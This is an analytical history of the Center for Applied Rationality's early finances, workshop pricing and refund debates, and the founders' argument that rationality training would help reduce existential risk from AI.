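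CFAR's first fundraising drive of its own raised $166,000 at the start of 2013. A year later, CFAR's *Our Winter Matching Drive* (2013) announced a match of up to $150,000, "almost twice the size" of the previous one, so the first match must have been a little over $75,000. If donors used all of it, the gifts and the match together would have totaled somewhat more than $150,000, which is consistent with the reported $166,000.

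CFAR thanked several donors by name during its second drive, though public copies of a charity's tax return omit donors' names. Matt Wage put up $50,000 of the matching money. Ben Hoffman, another 2011 participant, pledged $23,000 for lessons and research on epistemic rationality. Liron Shapira, who had spoken at the November workshop, also contributed to the match. A LessWrong user called pengvado gave $40,000, and CFAR's staff confirmed the amount after other readers wondered if it was a typo.

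### The tax returns

The figures in ProPublica's *Center for Applied Rationality* show how abruptly CFAR's finances changed once it began paying its own bills.

| | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Donations | $70,493 | $346,064 |
| Income from workshops and other programmes | $20,000 | $214,544 |
| Total revenue | $90,493 | $560,681 |
| Spending | $3,219 | $644,478 |
| Net assets at the end of the year | $87,524 | $3,727 |

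CFAR later told donors that in October 2012 it had "no money and little visible means of obtaining more". Most of the $90,493 therefore probably arrived in the last three months of the year, although the Institute may have been holding some earmarked gifts until CFAR was ready to receive them. The $20,000 from programmes equals only about five full fees for the November workshop. The three summer minicamps would have brought in about $70,000 at full price, so most of that money evidently went to the Institute, which also paid their costs.

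CFAR had $87,524 at the end of 2012, enough to last about seven weeks at the rate it spent money in 2013.

In 2013 CFAR spent $304,644 on its staff, including $42,000 each for Salamon, Galef and Michael Smith. That was $3,500 a month, up from $3,000 in 2012. Workshop expenses were $229,441. CFAR spent $83,797 more than it received and ended the year owing $30,000 on a loan.

Part of the deficit came from that summer's SPARC camp. Its direct costs were about $50,000, of which the technology companies Dropbox and Quixey paid $20,000. CFAR knew that running the camp would leave it out of money around the time of its winter appeal, but went ahead because it thought the camp might be very important. If the appeal had failed, CFAR could not have continued its main work.

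The 2013 figures also suggest that many participants paid much less than the advertised price. CFAR ran seven four-day workshops that year. If about twenty people came to each, $214,544 works out to an average fee of about $1,500. The true average depends on attendance and on when people paid, but the total equals only 55 full fees of $3,900, or about eight per workshop.

CFAR assured donors that they were not subsidising workshop participants, but donations paid for much of the staff time that the workshops depended on. By the end of 2013, CFAR expected to make about $25,000 from a full four-day workshop in the Bay Area, before salaries and office rent, so an extra workshop would help to cover its other costs. Salaries, rent and other fixed costs came to about $40,000 a month, or $480,000 a year, and covering them from fees alone would have taken about nineteen full workshops.

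### The case for charging participants

Salamon later gave a non-financial reason for charging. She preferred to take money from the people CFAR was teaching because CFAR would then be responsible to them. The staff had once imagined approaching the sort of people who give to art museums. Such donors might pay CFAR to improve the public's reasoning, in the hope that better-informed citizens would support laws the donors cared about.

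She wanted to avoid what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which one person acts on another's behalf but has different interests. Suppose a donor pays for a thousand strangers to take a course, expecting them to vote differently afterwards. The teachers then have a reason to change the students' votes, whether or not the students learn anything they would want to. If the students pay for the course themselves, a teacher who ignores what they want will soon run out of students.

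Salamon called this argument ironic in hindsight. CFAR was also helping MIRI and taking money from donors concerned about AI risk, while some of its students were rationality hobbyists who weren't necessarily looking for that. She had come to think this caused problems. The accounts support her qualification, since donations made up 62 per cent of CFAR's revenue in 2013 and fees 38 per cent. People on full scholarships also had no fee to withhold.

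Another drawback of charging is that people may not want to pay for the skill they most need. CFAR reported in 2013 that lessons on productivity and strategy had been easier to develop than lessons on epistemic rationality, partly because few people felt a need for the latter. People usually notice when they procrastinate but not when they hold a false belief. An organisation that depended entirely on fees would therefore be tempted to teach only productivity. A donor's influence helped here, because Hoffman's $23,000 paid for work on accurate beliefs, an original aim of CFAR's that customers were not demanding.

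### Was it worth $3,900?

In her 2013 announcement, Galef called the workshop a "low-risk" investment because CFAR would refund anyone who felt it had not been worth the money. In the comments, one reader congratulated the organisers on their rational marketing in charging $3,900 instead of $4,000. Another asked whether the fee paid for the workshop or kept CFAR open for the rest of the year. The same reader asked why anyone should trust a weekend retreat when even camps that claim to "cure" gay people have testimonials.

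One commenter replied that the fee covered the venue, finding participants, and the time spent on research and lessons. Another saw little practical difference, since CFAR had to stay open all year to run workshops at all, and admitted that the venues were good but "not $1000/night nice". The second reply was franker in acknowledging that participants were paying for the organisation as well as a long-weekend workshop.

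The reader also wondered why CFAR was teaching in person when other educators were moving online. A January participant answered that most of the value had come from meeting the instructors and other students, and that a five-minute conversation had completely changed his attitude to diet and exercise. He compared rationality to a martial art, which few people would try to learn from an online course. But the reader had learned more about dancing from a month of online videos and a partner than from two years of classes, to which someone replied that the partner was probably important.

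Muehlhauser, who had attended in March, gave the most detailed defence of the workshop's value. He acknowledged that readers might expect him to gain little, because he knew all the instructors, had once taught for CFAR and worked in the same office. But he called it one of the most useful weekends of his life. He had been sleeping well only one or two nights a week. At the workshop he learned to imagine each way a plan could fail and prepare for it, and Salamon helped him apply this to his sleep in a follow-up session. He set a time to leave the office, kept a jacket there for the walk home, and decided in advance that a taxi was worth the fare. He now slept well almost every night. Better sleep could easily be worth $3,900, but this is a single case, and he was a friend of the organisation.

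For most people, the total cost was higher than the fee. One reader of the November announcement estimated it at $6,000, including travel and time off work. Someone who values an hour at $30 would need to gain 200 hours to recover that, or about four hours a week for a year. A workshop could do this if it cured a serious sleep problem or led to a better job, but that is a lot to expect from slightly better habits.

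### The refund argument

The sharpest dispute was about the money-back guarantee, which gave participants a year to ask for a refund. By April 2013 CFAR had given two refunds, one to a man who had expected polish and suits, and the other to someone who had enjoyed the workshop but wasn't sure it would help enough with their current situation.

Supporters saw the refund offer as a sign of confidence, since each refund would cost thousands of dollars. A critic answered that people can be wrong about whether a course has helped them. They may blame themselves for not applying the lessons, remember successes better than failures, or be reluctant to admit that they wasted time and airfare, which no refund would cover. They might also worry that asking for money back would look disloyal to a community they wanted to join. CFAR's lessons were meant to correct some of these errors, including the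 sunk cost fallacy, so if the lessons worked, its graduates should have been less prone to them than most people.

Another critic compared a chemist's shop, which keeps its most valuable drugs in a locked cabinet, with a homeopathy shop, which has little need to guard against theft. By the same logic, offering refunds is a real risk for a painting school, whose students can easily see whether they have learned to paint, but much less of a risk for a school whose results are hard to judge. Someone replied that participants could pick something to get better at and check whether it improved. This works for sleep or cold calls, but it is much harder to apply to the accuracy of one's beliefs.

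The critics were right that having only two refunds was weak evidence that the workshops worked. Suppose 100 people had paid the full fee and half had gained too little to justify it. If one in 25 of those disappointed people had asked for a refund, CFAR would have made two refunds, returning $7,800 out of $390,000. The guarantee protected people who were sure they were dissatisfied and were willing to say so. One reader who expected to enjoy a workshop said he would never ask for a refund, so the risk was not low for him. He suggested pricing each session separately and refunding part of the price of sessions that participants rated poorly, though he doubted this was practical.

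The most useful suggestion was an experiment in which CFAR would keep selling its best workshop for $3,900 but also offer some cheap or free places. People who took those places might get either the real lessons or a motivational seminar full of impressive-sounding platitudes. After six months or a year, CFAR would compare what participants had achieved. The fair comparison would be between the two groups with cheap or free places, since people who can pay $3,900 differ from those who can't. Other readers worried about the sample size and about whether LessWrong readers would recognise the fake seminar.

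Money was also an obstacle. With 64 people in each group, enough to detect a respectable gain, food and lodging for four nights at 2012 rates would have cost between $46,080 and $58,880. That was more than half of what CFAR had in the bank at the start of 2013.

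## The case that better thinking would reduce existential risk

From 2012 to 2020, a large majority of CFAR's donations came from people worried about AI. In *What's going on at CFAR?* (2025), Anna Salamon recalled that they gave because CFAR found recruits for MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, or because they expected CFAR to help with AI risk in some other way. Teaching people about sunk costs could only indirectly help prevent a catastrophe, so these donors must have held several other beliefs as well.

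The Institute had made most of the argument in *Mini-camp on Rationality, Awesomeness, and Existential Risk*, its notice for the free camp of May 2011. It was paying for the camp because it needed "more rational, effective people" who could train to do research, fund research, or "otherwise exert influence toward good outcomes". The founders also thought that people who reasoned better would see how serious existential risk was, and at first they hoped that a saner public would make better decisions about it.

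In the comments on the notice, a donor asked how people who had attended the camps would reduce existential risk, and whether the Institute had a long-term plan or was "just trying some things out". The answer depends on which of these hopes the donor had in mind, because each needs different assumptions.

### Seeing the danger

In *Comment reply* (2022), Salamon wrote that she had believed people found it hard to take AI risk seriously because of gaps in their epistemic rationality. She therefore thought the right way to win them over was to improve their reasoning in general, not to get them to like the phrase "AI safety". She wanted Bayes' theorem in the curriculum partly because she thought it would help people follow the argument about AI.

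Suppose a man hears that advanced AI could kill everyone, and dismisses the idea because it sounds like a film. Studios would make films about killer robots whether or not the danger was real, so the resemblance is almost no evidence either way. Someone who had practised using Bayes' theorem might notice this. The man may also feel much the same about a disaster that kills a million people as about one that kills everybody, just as people offered nearly the same sum to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000.

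Lessons like these would reduce existential risk only if the Institute was right about AI, doubters were making this sort of mistake, and the lessons corrected it. If the Institute was wrong, good training should have made people worry less about AI.

The founders had little evidence on any of this in 2012. They could have adapted Yudkowsky's thought experiment about religion into a test in which the teacher never mentions AI risk, but this would have needed many more people than the 32 in the 2012 trial.

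Holden Karnofsky, who ran the charity evaluator GiveWell with a colleague, did not fit Salamon's theory well. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) wrote that he had read most of the Sequences and disagreed with very little in them. He also thought existential risk was a promising cause for donors. But he found the Institute's case for its work wrong and poorly argued, and thought it more than 90 per cent likely that its distinction between Friendly and unfriendly AI would turn out meaningless or unimportant.

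Whether or not Karnofsky was right, he probably did not need a lesson on Bayes' theorem. Much of the disagreement was about AI itself. He expected advanced software to work like Google Maps, which displays the best route and leaves the driver to decide, and he thought the Institute had assumed that such software would pursue goals of its own. Luke Muehlhauser agreed that the Institute's arguments were often vague, and in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012) he blamed a lack of time and money to write them up properly. If careful readers were unconvinced because the arguments were unclear, writing better papers would have been cheaper than founding a school.

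A commenter on Salamon's 2022 essay made the opposite objection, that the argument is too simple to need any training. The commenter had accepted it about fifteen years earlier after reading a short story about postage stamps, without knowing any Bayesian reasoning. They had met "quite dim people" who understood it at once, and very clever people who could not say what was wrong with it but still couldn't take it seriously. The commenter suggested that natural immunity to peer pressure might matter more, in which case CFAR should have looked for people who were already contrarian and correct instead of trying to make normal people that way.

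This is a reasonable challenge to Salamon's theory, but the commenter had reacted in the same way to overpopulation, asteroids and several other alarming ideas. Someone who immediately accepts ten startling arguments, only two of which are sound, will be wrong about the other eight. Training would be valuable if it helped people tell sound arguments from unsound ones. To find out whether it did, the staff would have had to test people on both kinds. Counting how many came to worry about AI would not have been enough, because that number also rises when teachers are merely persuasive.

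Salamon later suspected that this had happened. Some years after the founding, she developed an exercise in which people held a conversation with themselves about whether AI risk was real, to reconcile their gut expectations with their abstract beliefs. She meant it to improve their reasoning, but gave it a prominent place in some of CFAR's programmes largely because it often persuaded people to take AI risk seriously. She now thinks many participants used it to talk themselves into things they already wanted to believe. One man who had burnt out working on AI safety stopped worrying about his burnout after the exercise, returned to the work, and burnt out again about a year later.

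### Doing the research

When Salamon joined the field in 2008, about twenty people worked on AI risk, and she estimated that their hours added up to perhaps five full-time jobs. In such a small field, a camp could make a difference by producing only a few researchers. If 20 out of 100 participants came to care about AI risk because of a camp, two of them had the mathematical ability for the research, and one of those two found a paid job doing it, that person would have increased the 2008 workforce by a fifth.

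It matters a great deal whether the researcher would have joined anyway. The 2011 notice cited the visiting fellows programme as evidence that such ventures could be "fruitful", but the fellows had already wanted to help and had taken no course in reasoning. Their success was therefore a good argument for bringing such people together, but it did little to show that training them would help.

A new researcher also needed a salary, and by December 2012 the Singularity Institute seems to have been shorter of money than of candidates.

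Better evidence came later. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave CFAR $1,035,000 over two years, mainly because it thought the workshops drew talented people into effective altruism and work on AI risk. It believed the workshops had played a significant part in founding the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, and that a 2015 CFAR summer programme had recruited researchers for MIRI. But after evaluating MIRI's research, Open Philanthropy substantially lowered its estimate of the value of recruiting for MIRI. It also worried that CFAR might mainly attract people with no background in AI. The summer programme shows that CFAR could find researchers when it tried to, but this is only indirect support for the general camps of 2012.

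### Paying for the research

MIRI's report for December 2011 predicted that the new organisation would both raise the sanity waterline and bring "significant funding toward existential risk reduction", but gave no figure for the funding. Participants might start giving because they had come to see the danger, or give more because they had become more successful.

Readers of the 2011 notice had already discussed whether a camp might increase donations. One thought that people who benefited from a camp would be "incredibly more likely to donate for the rest of their lives", even if they never did any research. Another pointed out that the Institute could easily measure donations from a particular group and use them to judge the programme. A third was uncomfortable with holding a camp for this purpose and suggested, perhaps not entirely seriously, that "we should stick to the party line about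 raising the sanity waterline". A fourth found the idea of raising money this way reassuring.

The suggestion about measurement was excellent, because donations are far easier to count than improvements in reasoning. The Institute could have compared gifts from the 25 or so people at the first minicamp with gifts from the applicants who came closest to getting in. Muehlhauser said the minicamp had paid for itself through later donations, but he published no figures or comparison.

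The Institute had another way to find donors. The same December report said that Salamon and her colleague Carl Shulman had helped make members of the "optimal philanthropy" movement, which included groups such as Giving What We Can, aware of the case for reducing existential risk. It forecast significant funding from this too. Persuading people who had already decided to give to change where they gave was probably easier than persuading a programmer who wanted better work habits to become a donor.

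In practice, people worried about AI gave CFAR a good deal of money that might otherwise have gone to research. CFAR received $346,064 in donations in 2013. If just over half came from these donors, a smaller share than the large majority Salamon remembers for the whole period, they gave about $173,000. About 140 people attended CFAR's workshops that year, assuming twenty at each. To make up the difference, they would have had to give an average of about $1,240 more to existential risk work than they otherwise would have. A few wealthy participants could have given the full amount, but CFAR had to bring in that much before it added to the total funding for that work.

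### The public, or a chosen few

The hope of a saner public was the most ambitious part of the argument and had the least evidence. Even 100,000 students would be about one in 2,400 American adults. They could not decide an election by themselves, so their habits would have to spread, or reach lawmakers and the people who ran laboratories. The founders would also have needed lessons that worked without a good teacher. They had finished only one kata, and people found its booklets boring.

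CFAR's plan narrowed early. In the discussion of her 2022 essay, Salamon first wrote that CFAR had always concentrated on "fairly small sets of people" who might greatly benefit the world, for instance by contributing to AI safety. After a critic quoted an early post about katas for high schools and colleges, she acknowledged that the original plan had been much broader.

In an early statement of CFAR's aims, Salamon wrote that she hoped instead to create a community of people who were competent, formed accurate beliefs and wanted to do good. Competent people with false beliefs may do harm, and accurate beliefs achieve nothing unless someone acts on them. Selecting people who already had two of these qualities was much easier than teaching all three to strangers.

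The choice between the two audiences is closer than it looks. Suppose CFAR has $390,000. It can give 100 people a $3,900 workshop, or give 100,000 people a set of exercises at $3.90 each. If one in 20 workshop participants goes on to do valuable work because of it, the workshop produces five such people. The exercises would match that if they had the same effect on one person in 20,000. The case for the workshop depends on the belief that printed exercises would help fewer people than that, and the staff had more reason to believe this after the trials of early 2012.

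A commenter argued that CFAR should train many people even if it wanted only a few outstanding ones. Someone who wants ten heroes can train the ten most promising candidates, or train 10,000 people and see who turns out best. The second method might well find better heroes, because talent is hard to spot in advance and some of the chosen ten may not want to come. CFAR could also have combined the two by offering extra training to the best of the 10,000. The argument is good only if CFAR knew how to train that many people.

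CFAR still made some effort to reach the public. It helped with a rationality class at Berkeley and gave more financial aid to applicants who seemed likely to teach others. Galef began *The Scout Mindset*, her book for general readers, while she worked there. But by 2025 only about 1,900 people had attended one of CFAR's longer programmes, fewer than 2 per cent of even 100,000.

### Did the Institute have anything to teach?

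Karnofsky published his criticism just before the first 2012 minicamp. He noted that the Institute was about to spin off a group to train people in rationality, yet he knew of no compelling evidence that the Institute's staff or supporters were unusually rational. He enjoyed the Sequences but did not count them as evidence, because a person can write accurate essays on what makes a good basketball player without being one.

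Karnofsky would have been more impressed by successful companies, prestigious awards, clear innovations or accumulated wealth. Yudkowsky himself had written that a rationalist should be the person "smiling from on top of a giant heap of utility". Karnofsky also cited the 2009 theft of $118,803 from the Institute, more than a fifth of that year's budget, as a major failure of hiring or financial controls.

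Karnofsky thought that unfounded confidence was already doing damage. When people rejected the Institute's arguments, its supporters seemed to conclude that those people were less rational, when they should have re-examined the arguments. He also thought the Institute was too inclined to hire and listen to people who shared its assumptions. It spent much of its time on activities such as LessWrong posts and rationality training, and he could not see how these were connected to safe AI. If the Institute believed that more rational people would support its mission, he wrote, it was even more important to test whether its own views came from superior rationality, but he saw no sign of such tests.

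Muehlhauser replied on 10 July, the day CFAR legally took its name. He conceded that the Institute's staff, "myself included", had often overestimated their own rationality, and that its leaders had often been "pretty irrational about organizational development". One reason he gave colleagues for helping to launch CFAR was that they needed to become more rational themselves. That was a reasonable motive for founding CFAR, but it was little evidence that they were qualified to teach rationality.

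He defended the Institute's attention to movement-building. A Friendly AI team would need at least a few million dollars a year and a community large enough to include some exceptional mathematicians who cared about AI risk. The Institute had neither until very recently, so it had built an audience first.

His other defence was that rationality predicts success only weakly, at least at the levels anyone then knew how to teach. In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, he joked that anyone who wanted success more reliably should try "inheriting a billion dollars". Karnofsky answered that rationality was a strong but imperfect predictor among people as privileged as the Institute's supporters.

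Muehlhauser's point supports the Institute's case but weakens CFAR's. Suppose rationality and income have a weak correlation of 0.2, and that the link is causal. A workshop that raised someone's rationality by half a standard deviation would then raise their income by a tenth of a standard deviation, or $4,000 a year if incomes have a standard deviation of $40,000. With a correlation of 0.5, the gain would be $10,000. Participants would benefit from either gain, but few would become major donors as a result. The 2012 trial was also too small to detect gains of either size reliably.

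Karnofsky's test also has a weakness, because wealth and awards are mainly evidence of instrumental rationality, while the founders' argument about AI depended more on accurate beliefs. A person could be right about the danger without getting rich. But the Institute needed some other way to show its judgement was good, and predictions about AI several decades ahead could not be checked soon enough to do that.

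### What the founders wanted

AI risk remained "a substantial motivation" for Salamon after CFAR stopped teaching it. She thought it did not substantially motivate Galef and some of the others. Her own motivation showed in her efforts to keep control of the organisation, what she wanted in the curriculum, and whom she chose to admit.

In her 2025 retrospective, she also gives a more personal purpose. She had worked on CFAR, initially at Yudkowsky's suggestion, to create a community where people working on AI risk would feel less alienated from those around them. This purpose is different from making outsiders see the danger, and it does not appear in the 2011 documents. She may have come to value it later, or it may have seemed out of place in a strategic plan.

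Galef's public case for CFAR fits Salamon's description of her. According to the Singularity Institute's summary of her 2012 Summit talk, she argued that training smart people to make rational decisions was "crucial to a better future". The summary mentions people's happiness and effectiveness but not AI, although the Institute had founded the conference and much of the audience would have welcomed the subject. A speech introducing a new organisation is not a full account of her motives.

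Michael Smith almost certainly wrote *Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025), a LessWrong essay about the community's fear of AI. The writer joined the community in 2011 and refers to CFAR's staff as "we". He remembers a shared vision of extremely competent, sane people who would raise the sanity waterline in many fields, and perhaps for the whole human race. He says people came to the first workshops partly out of fear of AI and at least partly out of "excitement and hope". He also recalls that the Institute's training programmes had left it little time for research.

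Andrew Critch came closest to stating a purpose in his plans for SPARC, CFAR's summer school. Those plans are compatible with Salamon's hopes, but Critch's examples of large-scale decisions were about public policies and charities.

These differences did not have to cause trouble in 2012. Someone who wanted to prevent a catastrophe and someone who wanted people to run their lives better could both teach the value of information. They were more likely to disagree about whom to admit, because a mathematician and a restaurant owner might benefit equally from a workshop, but only the mathematician was likely to work on Friendly AI.

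### What participants knew

The motive was in the title of the 2011 camp, and the Institute explained in the notice why it was paying. One reader asked how to describe the camp to parents "without it sounding like a cult". Others suggested calling it an internship at an AI research institution, and one advised not mentioning existential risk if the parents would find it too strange.

The 2012 minicamps included a class or two on AI safety, but CFAR then dropped the subject from its official programme. Dropping the classes was not deceptive in itself, and it spared participants a lecture they had not asked for. But some organisers still cared whether participants would later work on AI risk or fund that work, and applicants could easily have been unaware of this.

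The Institute disclosed the connection in its public progress reports, but a programmer who heard about a workshop from a friend had no reason to read them. It would have been enough to add a sentence to the application form saying that some of the staff hoped participants would help with AI risk and took this into account in admissions.

That sentence might have put some applicants off CFAR. In late 2016, CFAR announced in *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* that it would focus on AI safety. A participant in that year's May workshop, who was sceptical of much of MIRI's work on AI, replied that they had been willing to come partly because CFAR was separate from MIRI, "or at least pretends to be separate". Another commenter feared that an explicit focus on AI would put people under even more pressure to accept that the subject was important, when they should think it through for themselves.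 Openness therefore had a disadvantage, but the people who most needed the information were those who would have stayed away if they had it.

The criticism sharpened after Salamon's 2022 essay. One commenter, who had not followed CFAR closely, wondered how open it had been about offering a mixture of rationality training and "AI-Safety evangelism". Salamon replied that both the mixture and CFAR's openness about it had varied from year to year. Another critic found her account of CFAR's real aims plausible but thought it did not excuse CFAR's public statements, which had led many people to expect a campaign to raise the sanity waterline.

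Salamon largely agreed. "I do think our public statements were deceptive," she wrote, adding that this kind of deception was common but still bad. The staff had many conflicting hopes for CFAR and avoided contradicting anyone who expected it to fulfil all of them. People liked CFAR and gave it money when it sounded as if it would do everything. She also wished the staff had chosen a better name.

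She wrote that many of the staff had sincerely tried to improve participants' reasoning, and had helped a good number of them. But she and some others had also tried to make participants more likely to do what the staff thought would help the world, and had drawn them into ways of thinking that made them "easier to influence and control". She would not have described it like that at the time. Her admissions cover many years of workshops and fundraising, so they apply less to the summer of 2012, when AI was still on the timetable, than to later years.

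### Looking back

Salamon had hoped that caring about human survival would keep the teaching honest, because people who badly need a technique to work have a reason to find out whether it does. In *Comment reply* she explains why this mostly failed. Staff could learn within days whether participants were impressed, and perhaps within months whether they were moving towards careers in AI safety, but it could take decades to learn whether a lesson had helped make AI safe, so they responded to the results they could see. She makes an exception for some later programmes that supported MIRI's research, where people could judge a technique by whether it helped someone solve a problem.

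By 2025 Salamon also thought that fear had narrowed her interest in other people. "I was scared about AI risk, all the time," she wrote in *What's going on at CFAR?*. At workshops she paid most attention to people who might work on AI safety, donate, or spread CFAR's culture, and was too tired to take much interest in someone with an unfamiliar skill. This made it harder for CFAR to learn from many kinds of capable people, as she had wanted when it invited entrepreneurs in 2012.

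*Consider chilling out in 2028* argues that CFAR ran great workshops but turned nobody into Ender Wiggin, the child genius who commands a fleet in *Ender's Game*. It says the staff "knew how to gather impressive people but not how to create them". If that is right, the parts of the founders' argument that only required gathering people, such as finding researchers and donors, could still have worked. But gathering people could not make the public saner, because most people would not be selected.

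In the essay, the writer also suggests that CFAR's main contribution to AI safety was arguably its "key role in inspiring Elon Musk to create OpenAI", which he offers as an example of work on AI risk that may have brought advanced AI closer. He gives no details, and Musk had other reasons to be interested in AI. But the 2011 notice assumed that people who took the danger seriously would "exert influence toward good outcomes", and a person can believe AI is dangerous and still respond by building it.

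Salamon restarted CFAR's workshops in 2025, but she no longer asks people to attend, work for CFAR or donate on the grounds that it will help with AI risk. If CFAR cannot support itself without that argument, she plans to close it.
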